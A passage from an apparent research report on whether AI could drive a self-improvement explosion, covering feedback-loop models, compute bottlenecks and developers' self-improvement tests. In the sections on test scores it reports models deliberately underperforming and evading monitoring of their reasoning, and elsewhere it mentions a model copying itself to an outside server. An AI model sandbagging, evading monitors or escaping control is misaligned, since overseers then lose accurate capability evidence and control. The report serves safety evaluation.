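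Even a ratio of 1 gives only steady growth if every round takes equally long. Gains of 10% a month would roughly triple performance every year. For growth to run away, the gains must also get bigger or the rounds shorter. If the first 10% gain took 30 days and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many rounds would fit into 300 days. In practice, some physical limit would prevent this. Shorter rounds don't make up for shrinking gains, though. If the gains and round times both halve each round, performance still rises by the same 21% in total, only sooner.

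Most of the loops in earlier sections had ratios below 1. SEAL's progress slowed after two rounds, R-Zero's models eventually got worse, and the two groups of runs in Weco's ignition test finished at almost the same score. J-Zero was still improving after ten rounds, but systems that improve more slowly may take longer to level off. All of these experiments kept the base model or the range of tasks small, so they are weak evidence about a company that trains one frontier model after another.

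### The feedback model and its parameter r

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, is the best-known attempt to do this arithmetic for AI research as a whole. It considers what would happen if AI systems did all the research on AI software while the stock of chips stayed the same. Software here means everything except the chips, including data, training methods and scaffolds.

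In its simplified example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after enough papers the software becomes twice as efficient. The same chips can then run two AI researchers. Ideas also get harder to find, so the next doubling takes more papers. The outcome depends on how many more:

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed if each doubling takes 3 times as many | Months | Papers needed if each doubling takes 1.5 times as many | Months |
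|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Progress slows if each doubling of the workforce requires three times as many papers as the one before. If each doubling requires only 50% more papers, it takes three quarters as long as the one before, and all the doublings together would take eight months.

Forethought summarises this in a parameter r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of software then takes

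2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 1, the doublings all take equally long. If r is 0.7, each takes 35% longer than the last, and if r is 3, each takes 37% less time. An r above 1 therefore means a software intelligence explosion, and an r below 1 means that progress fizzles out.

Software could still improve dramatically before the gains fizzle out. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software becomes about 30 times as good in roughly 300 days. An r slightly below 1 is therefore little comfort to someone worried about the pace of progress, as in the weak claim.

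To estimate r, Forethought compared how fast software had improved with how fast research effort had grown. It drew on Epoch AI's estimates, which had central values of 1.4 for image recognition (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 and 1.1 for two kinds of mathematical problem solver. These figures mostly omit new capabilities and improvements made after training, so Forethought raised its best guess to between 1 and 4. It then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers had made the historical gains while their supply of chips was growing quickly.

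The final range is an estimate, and much of it depends on rough adjustments. It includes both outcomes in which the gains accelerate and outcomes in which they die out.

### When people still do part of the research

Forethought assumes full automation because its feedback loop needs a workforce that grows whenever the software improves. More efficient software lets the same chips run more automated researchers, but it doesn't add human ones. If people still have to do an essential part of the work, that part eventually limits the pace of the rest, even when r is well above 1.

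Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, replaces full automation with a share of research tasks that AI can perform. The share can rise towards 100% without ever reaching it. Two things then have to improve quickly enough:

- Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of computing on the tasks it can already perform.
- Capability is the share of tasks it can perform at all.

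If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people become the bottleneck, as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing must be spread over more tasks, and the total amount of AI labour doesn't grow. Each kind of improvement has its own version of r, and both must be above 1 for an explosion.

For efficiency, Tadepalli's central estimate is 1.07. The computing needed for a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research staff have grown by a factor of about 2.4, so the two rates nearly match. For capability, the central estimate is 3.45. It is based on METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with 50% reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still required people. If people still had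 to do half of the research, one doubling would reduce their share to 20% and a second would reduce it to 8%.

Both estimates are very uncertain. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect how much the published estimates vary. Better data on efficiency would reduce the uncertainty more than better data on all the other inputs combined.

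The strong claim needs at least one narrow route to keep shrinking the human share of research. A model that gets better only at writing kernels improves efficiency but leaves that share unchanged, so it can't cause an explosion however good it becomes. Data and environments are more promising, because a successor trained on them may be able to do tasks that its predecessor could not.

The estimate for capability is probably too optimistic about this. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no longer ones. But the best models still do little better than chance at comparing two research proposals, which takes a person much less time than many of the programming tasks that models now complete. If research judgement is hard for models for reasons other than how long it takes, models won't automate it just by reaching a longer time horizon.

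*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. The paper measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. It roughly estimates that, for the loop to sustain itself, each extra point must raise effective research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research effort at least 15% more effective.

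The figure seems to have been lower than that. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, the index rose by 16 points. Even if engineers became four times as productive over that period, as Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey, the gain per point would be

4^(1/16) = 1.09

or 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think that the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. They also think that the gain per point has been increasing, so an average over 16 points may understate what the latest point is worth. Their result is consistent with Tadepalli's, because a loop can be too weak to sustain itself now and become strong enough as AI takes over more of the work.

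### Whether computing is the bottleneck

None of these calculations shows what happens if researchers need more computing for their experiments. Tadepalli counts only the computing needed to run AI researchers and leaves experiments for future work. If a million AI researchers have to share the same chips to test their ideas, most may have to wait.

The dispute is about how easily labour can replace computing. Better researchers might design smaller experiments, stop failing ones early or predict results without running them. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which companies increase computing per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. If σ is above 1, more labour can largely make up for a lack of computing, but if it is below 1, the amount of computing sets a ceiling on progress, however much labour there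 is.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the staff, wages and computing of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got two opposite answers:

- Counting all research computing alike, the elasticity was 2.58, so labour could easily replace computing.
- Counting experiments close in size to the largest training runs, it was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Labour could hardly replace experiments at all.

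The estimates differ because computing became much cheaper while training runs became much larger. As the price of computing fell, companies bought far more of it per employee, which looks like substituting computing for labor. But the cost of an experiment nearly as large as the largest training runs rose faster than wages, and companies kept paying for such experiments, which suggests they couldn't do without them.

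Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one per company per year, and for lack of better data they assumed that research computing was always a third of training computing. They acknowledge that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. An Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues puts 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 into experiments rather than final training runs. The categories may not match exactly, but this figure is hard to reconcile with the one-third assumption.

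Forethought had already argued against a tight bottleneck a few months earlier, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It calculated how much faster software could improve with unlimited AI labour and no additional computing. If labour and computing start out equally important, the limit is

2^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Elasticity of substitution | Fastest possible progress, compared with today |
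|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 or more | No ceiling |

Estimates from other industries give ceilings between about 2 and 100 times. Forethought considers anything below 10 implausible for AI, because researchers have options that a washing machine factory doesn't, such as testing ideas on small models first. It also points out that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so fewer near-frontier experiments were possible as the previous decade went on. If those experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed.

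Forethought also argues that progress needs only one route that uses little computing, and that narrow routes such as improving scaffolds or a cycle of self-generated data might be enough. This is a fair reply to the claim that limited computing must stop all progress. But such a route also has to produce large enough gains, and the scaffold searches described earlier seemed to level off while the model stayed fixed. Forethought put the chance of an explosion despite the bottleneck at only 10–40%, defining an explosion as a gain within a year equivalent to 100,000 times more training computing.

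Later replies have mostly been less optimistic about progress without more computing. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing to find and validate. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, consider an elasticity of exactly 1, where there is no hard ceiling. They estimate that computing accounts for about two thirds of research spending, which leaves a third for labour. This reduces their central estimates of r to a third of their previous values, from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for image recognition.

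In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues called Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. They added that some algorithms help only when training runs are large enough, so a company that stopped adding chips might find excellent algorithms but be unable to benefit from them. They also reported some evidence that companies see value in using their computing for AI labour. In July, OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, though it had presumably started very small.

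Ho and Whitfill think more analysis of historical data won't resolve whether more thought can replace more experiments. To test this directly, they suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much progress each group makes.

Whether the gains compound probably varies among the narrow routes. A shortage of computing would slow the kernel and scaffold routes least, because their trials use little of it, but those routes also have the clearest limits on improvement.

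### Whether the routes strengthen each other

Several routes together can speed up the work by more than the product of their separate speedups. Suppose three routes each make a different quarter of the work ten times faster. By Amdahl's law, any one of them alone makes the whole about 1.29 times as fast. All three together make it about 3.1 times as fast, compared with 2.1 times if their separate speedups were multiplied, because each route reduces the slow work that limits the effect of the others.

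Feedback loops can combine in a similar way, so narrow routes that are each too weak to make progress accelerate may still do so together. Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of a loop by how much a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the amount of further improvement made in a given time. Progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1. Suppose that building on existing ideas contributes 0.3, and that loops through training data and environments contribute 0.4 each. With only one of those two loops, the total is 0.7, which is too low for progress to accelerate by itself. With both, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates.

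Within a loop, however, the strengths of the links multiply, so a long chain can be weak. Imagine that faster kernels pay for more environments, the environments train a better writer of data, and the data produces a model that writes faster kernels. If each of the three links passes on half of the improvement, an initial gain of 10% comes back as

10% × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25%

and all the later rounds together raise the total only to about 11.4%. Some links may be much weaker than this, since a 23% faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. Others could amplify the gain, for instance if a few new environments taught the model a skill that it could use everywhere.

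Cunningham and colleagues also explain why a loop that starts strongly may not last. If AI improves only one of two components that training needs, the other soon accounts for most of the cost, and the loop produces only a temporary "growth spurt". A component can also run out of room to improve, as a kernel does when it approaches the limits of its chip. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so the narrow routes seem likely to produce such spurts. A spurt could still be large enough to matter for safety, especially if it produced a model that could work on the remaining bottleneck.

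Feedback loops outside AI software could add to the gains. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes other research sectors and the extra research that a richer economy can pay for. In its simulation, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. But this again assumes full automation of software research, which the narrow routes would have to bring about.

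There is little experimental evidence on combining these routes. Among the experiments described earlier, J-Zero comes closest, because its solver kept improving for longer when the judge learned too. This is an interaction between two routes, but the model was small and people decided how the parts fitted together. DeepSeek uses faster kernels, model-built environments and distillation in the same model, which shows that the routes are compatible but not how much each strengthens the others.

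Chen and colleagues know of no measurement in the 1,250 papers they surveyed that follows a single system as it improves its outputs, then its evaluator and then its research method. They mention a case of "scientific amnesia", in which a system's results improved from one research campaign to the next but it accumulated no knowledge about how to do research. Their survey ends in July 2026, so it would not include any later measurement.

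Experimenters could test directly whether the gains compound by giving four copies of a model the same budget to build a successor. One copy would get faster kernels, another better environments, a third both and the fourth neither. The experimenters would then measure how much work each successor needed to make a further improvement of a given size. If the successor built with both needed less work than expected from the separate effects, the two routes would be reinforcing each other.

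## What current tests of ability and pace would notice

Developers currently rely on evidence that is easier to gather than an experiment with four successors. They give a model short tasks taken from AI development, and some also estimate how fast they are progressing. The tasks would reveal a model that was very good at writing kernels, but are much less likely to reveal one that was very good at making data or environments that improve its successor. Measures of pace might register that ability only once the successor existed.

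### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes five tests of self-improvement, which replaced older tests that had become uninformative. Models were scoring near the top of the scale on one of the older tests, and another contained problems that no model could have solved under the test conditions. Unsolvable problems are especially troublesome when arguing that a model lacks an ability, because failing them looks the same as lacking the ability.

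The first test uses 41 bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments, which took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. OpenAI expects debugging to be an early sign of research ability, since it often takes a lot of searching but no new infrastructure. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41 bugs, below the level OpenAI treats as indicating High capability. Each bug is worth 2.4 percentage points, so a few bugs could decide whether a model reaches that level. The test also includes six tasks that require the model to rediscover misbehaviour or faulty environments from real experiments, without being told what to look for.

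In KernelGen 1P, the model writes kernels for OpenAI's own hardware. The kernels must produce correct results faster than a baseline, without tricks such as doing the work on the host computer. OpenAI reports strong results but, as with the debugging test, does not mention fine-tuning the model on demonstrations first.

NanoGPT gives the model one H100 GPU and code that trains a small language model, and asks it to reach a target quality as fast as possible. The score is

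(baseline time − new time) / baseline time

with a minimum of zero. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means it trains about 3.6 times as fast as the baseline. A solution twice as fast as that would score 86%, and one ten times as fast would score 97%. The scale therefore squeezes together the differences that matter most to a developer who wants to fit more training runs into a day. GPT-6 Astra beat the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI cautions that the test doesn't show an ability to design and operate pretraining at the frontier.

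PostTrainBench Lite is a shorter version of the post-training test described earlier, with five hours instead of ten and 12 combinations of base model and benchmark instead of 28. The score is

(agent's model − base model) / (official tuned model − base model)

and it can't go below 0 or above 1. If the base model gets 20% on a benchmark and the official version gets 60%, an agent whose model reaches 50% scores 0.75. Agents whose models reach 60% and 90% both score 1. The formula would count a result like the earlier win over Google's own tuned model as a tie.

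The fifth test, MLE-Bench Revised, consists of 72 machine learning contests. It measures general skill at building and training models more than any one narrow route.

OpenAI did not give GPT-6 Astra a High rating for self-improvement, despite its strong results on kernels. That is reasonable if the rating measures whether a model can serve as a research engineer's assistant. It also means that a model can excel at one narrow route to self-improvement without changing its overall rating.

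### How long the September result lasted

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on November 17, eleven weeks after the card for GPT-6 Astra. This time OpenAI rated its top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, High for self-improvement. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

This is close to the earlier hypothetical case of a model that fails a test in September and has a more capable successor by December. The September rating may have been accurate, but neither rating shows how much GPT-6 Astra contributed to GPT-6.2 Astra, which is what someone worried about self-improvement would most want to know.

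The ratings also don't establish when OpenAI first had a model at the High level. According to the card, as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is the first such model that OpenAI has deployed externally. A company could use an equally capable model internally for some time before deploying one externally, and a model has the best chance of working on its successor when it is used internally.

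OpenAI responded to the High rating with closer monitoring and more checks of the model's alignment. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, this shifts the safety argument from inability towards control and trustworthiness. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for admitting that the model had reached the threshold, but doubts that the new measures would be enough when it mattered most.

### Whether a low score means inability

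A model can score badly on purpose. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. OpenAI says that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. The findings are therefore much stronger evidence that Astra can hide an ability when asked than that it would do so unasked. According to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, the later GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning.

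Other faults make scores too high. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, notes that many tests draw on public code and contests, which could leak into a model's training data and inflate its score. For a safety case, a score that is too high is better than one that is too low, because the developer would overestimate the danger.

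The paper also mentions that results depend on the scaffold, and that most tests have the model work alone, though in practice it works with people. Both can make a model look less useful than it is. Training can also make a large difference, as in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. A developer whose argument relies on a model's inability would therefore have to report its score after a serious attempt to raise it.

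### Which routes the tests cover

The table compares OpenAI's September suite with the two speed tests that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 5 in July, one on kernels and one on a small training program.

| Route | OpenAI's September suite | Anthropic's two speed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Indirectly: agents in PostTrainBench Lite have to construct training data | Not tested |
| Reward functions | Indirectly at most: those agents may choose reinforcement learning | Not tested |
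| Training environments | Indirectly: some debugging tasks involve finding faulty environments | Not tested |
| Distillation | Indirectly at most: agents may train on answers that other models wrote | Not tested |
| Scaffolds | Not tested | Not tested |
| Kernels and training code | Directly: KernelGen 1P and NanoGPT | Directly |

Both companies test models directly on kernels and training code, probably because these are the easiest to check. Data and environments are more likely to give a successor new abilities, but OpenAI's suite covers them only through tasks designed to measure something else.

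PostTrainBench Lite comes closest to testing whether a model can improve another one. But its base models have between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, so the agent is far more capable than the model it is training. Almost anything the agent knows about mathematics or code could help a model that small. A high score is therefore little evidence that the agent could improve a successor as capable as itself.

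Anthropic came closer to that with an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a stronger model, but the experiment measured behaviour rather than capabilities and was not part of the company's threshold tests.

It is odd that current tests omit distillation, because developers clearly think that training on their models' answers can improve other models. OpenAI, for example, strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation for GPT-6.2. OpenAI could train a student model on GPT-6.2's answers and measure how much the student improves, which would help with both problems.

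Scaffolds affect every test of an agent, but testers usually hold them fixed. In MLE-Bench Revised, however, OpenAI uses a special scaffold with extra computing power to produce strong solutions, then scores ordinary attempts by how they rank against those solutions. This could show how much a human-made scaffold adds, but not whether the model could have written it.

Part of the difficulty is the amount of compute that realistic tests need. OpenRSI, a research community whose partners include the University of Washington and UC Berkeley, is building a set of tests from real model-development projects and scoring agents against the recipes that people used. The test set is still a preview. One sample task is to post-train a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model using synthetic reinforcement learning tasks in five domains. A single run takes 20,864 H100 GPU-hours, or about 21 hours on 1,000 GPUs,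 while PostTrainBench Lite takes at most five GPU-hours. A large developer could run the bigger task a few times, but probably not enough to measure small differences between models.

### What the company's own figures show about pace

Measures of pace should in principle detect gains that no test covers. Anthropic has published several figures on its pace, but it is cautious about the most impressive ones.

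The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code and not their quality.

Some of the extra work is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The company would probably have left most of those errors alone, so the fixes shouldn't count as four years of progress towards the next model.

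The staff poll partly avoids this problem. In March, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic finds this broadly plausible but thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. People had to imagine doing their jobs without AI, which must be hard for someone who hasn't written code by hand for months.

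Even if the fourfold figure were right, it would not mean that AI progress was four times as fast. In Cotra's simple model, four times the labour makes algorithmic progress twice as fast. In the earlier example of a normal year, algorithms would then contribute a factor of nine instead of three, so the year's total would be

3 × 9 = 27

instead of 9. That is one and a half years of normal progress, because 27 is 9 × 3 and the last factor of three is half a year's worth. This may be why Anthropic could report in August that AI had not yet doubled its pace, although its researchers had given much higher estimates of their own output in March.

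The best-known outside trend is the length of task that models can complete. According to Anthropic, this length used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. But the doubling time depends heavily on which models are compared. Anthropic's own examples are about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year after that. These three points alone show a slowdown, from a doubling time of under three months in the first year to four months in the second.

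This measure has also started to run out of hard enough tasks. METR could establish only that Mythos Preview managed at least 16 hours, near the upper end of what its tests could measure, and those tests can't detect acceleration beyond their hardest task.

### Attribution

If a company's models start improving twice as fast, the company has probably also hired more people and bought more chips. Measuring how much of the speedup came from AI requires estimating what the same people would have achieved with the same chips and no AI.

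An experiment can isolate AI's contribution to research more cleanly than company-wide trends can. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing people, AI systems, and teams of both on the same research tasks. But skilled participants are expensive, and the results apply only to the tasks tested. Company-wide trends cover the whole process but leave the cause uncertain, so METR had good reason to be tentative about its figure of 80% for AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration.

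The comparison would also help show how much people are still needed. If systems working alone did better than teams, that would suggest more of the work could be automated. If teams did better, people would still be contributing something, but the experimenters would have to study how the teams worked to find out what.

### What other figures could add

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics and recommend using them together because each has weaknesses. Several could give earlier signs of a narrow route than the quality of finished models would. One is how a company divides its computing between activities. A company whose model was writing and checking huge amounts of training data would presumably spend more computing on running models internally, and the increase would be visible before any successor was trained on the data. Another is a list of what AI systems may do without human approval.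 The list would show whether the company had allowed a self-improvement loop to run without that approval, though it wouldn't measure progress.

Another metric is how much the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls each year. If a score takes half as much computing this year as last year, efficiency has doubled. This metric should capture gains from better data and training methods. But the paper counts computing in arithmetic operations, so the metric could miss the kernel route almost entirely, because a kernel that does the same operations in half the time leaves the count unchanged. To detect that gain, the developer would also have to track chip-hours or cost.

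OpenAI has recently published a different kind of trend. On November 22, its chief scientist released the company's internal perplexity curve from GPT-3.5 onwards, as reported in 钛媒体's *困惑度，为什么成了衡量RSI进度的“度量衡”？*, an article in the Chinese business press about using perplexity to measure progress towards self-improvement. Perplexity is a way of expressing the pretraining goal described at the start. If L is the average logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the true next token, its perplexity is

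e^(−L)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gave every true token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Perplexity can show small gains, and it does not rely on a set of tasks that models eventually master. But a better scaffold would not change it, and a faster kernel would change it only if the developer used the saved time to train for longer. Lambert's warning about relying on prediction error also applies.

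Besides pace, Chan and colleagues want companies to track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI development needs and how much it gets. They suggest recording how many defects turn up in AI's work and how often AI systems try to subvert research. Progress could continue at the same speed while models did more of the work and people checked less of it. A threshold based on speed would miss this shift, even though the shift would bring the company closer to a closed loop.

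Companies may not want to publish such figures. The paper proposes that governments collect some of them confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide one company that was moving much faster than the others.

### Gains made outside the developer

A company's rate of progress reflects only what happens inside the company. For example, outsiders built AIDE² and the Darwin Gödel Machine around companies' models. Neither system would have shown up in those companies' rates of progress, at least until the companies' staff adopted the same ideas.

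Open or stolen weights make the problem larger, because outsiders could use the routes that change a model's weights. A misaligned model that copied itself to a rented server would also not show up in a measure of its developer's pace.

Outsiders usually have much less computing power. That is somewhat reassuring about kernels and about searches that need many large training runs, but much less so about scaffolds and small batches of training data.

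### What an inability argument would have to show

A developer can no longer plausibly argue that models lack the skill to speed up kernels, since they already beat people on both of Anthropic's speed tests. It would have to argue that the gains are small. It could measure how much of its training time each kernel takes, calculate how close each one is to the chip's limits, and add up the possible savings. It would then have to show that using the saved time for more experiments or longer training wouldn't produce a dangerous successor.

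A test of whether a model can improve a successor through training data would have to let the model write the data, with access to code interpreters and any other checks it could obtain, and then measure the successor on tasks outside the loop. The test would need more than one round, because some loops keep improving for many rounds while others soon go wrong. The successor should also be about as capable as the model itself, since results from small models may understate the danger.

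Training environments need a similar test. The developer would have to train a model in them and measure how much it learned that was useful elsewhere, and whether it learned to cheat. Just counting the environments that work would be misleading. To test reward functions, the developer could choose a task that the successor can't yet do, let the model try many candidate rewards, and compare the best result with one from a human-written reward. The final score would have to come from a measure the model couldn't access during the search.

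To test for improvement through distillation, a developer would need to train student models on answers the model produced with extra time, tools and attempts. The developer would have to show that no student of similar size became much better than its teacher at the skills that matter, and that repeating the process soon stopped helping. The tests would also have to include students that learn from several specialist models.

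The developer should give the model a long time to rewrite its own scaffold, then repeat all the other tests with the best version. Otherwise the developer has measured the model only in a scaffold that somebody else chose.

The developer would then have to test the routes together. As the earlier arithmetic showed, two loops that are each too weak to keep accelerating may be strong enough in combination, so finding the model incapable on each of the six routes separately would not show that it is incapable overall. There might also be a seventh route that nobody has thought of.

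Such a test would be demanding, and the full version would be dangerous, because it would mean running a capable model in a closed loop to see whether its self-improvement gets out of control. A developer could make the test safer by limiting computing power, stopping after each round and having people inspect the successor before continuing. The developer would then have to extrapolate from a few supervised rounds to many unsupervised ones. If the gains shrank quickly with every round, that would be fairly convincing evidence that the improvement would level off. If they held steady or grew, the developer would have to rely on control of the model or on evidence about its goals.
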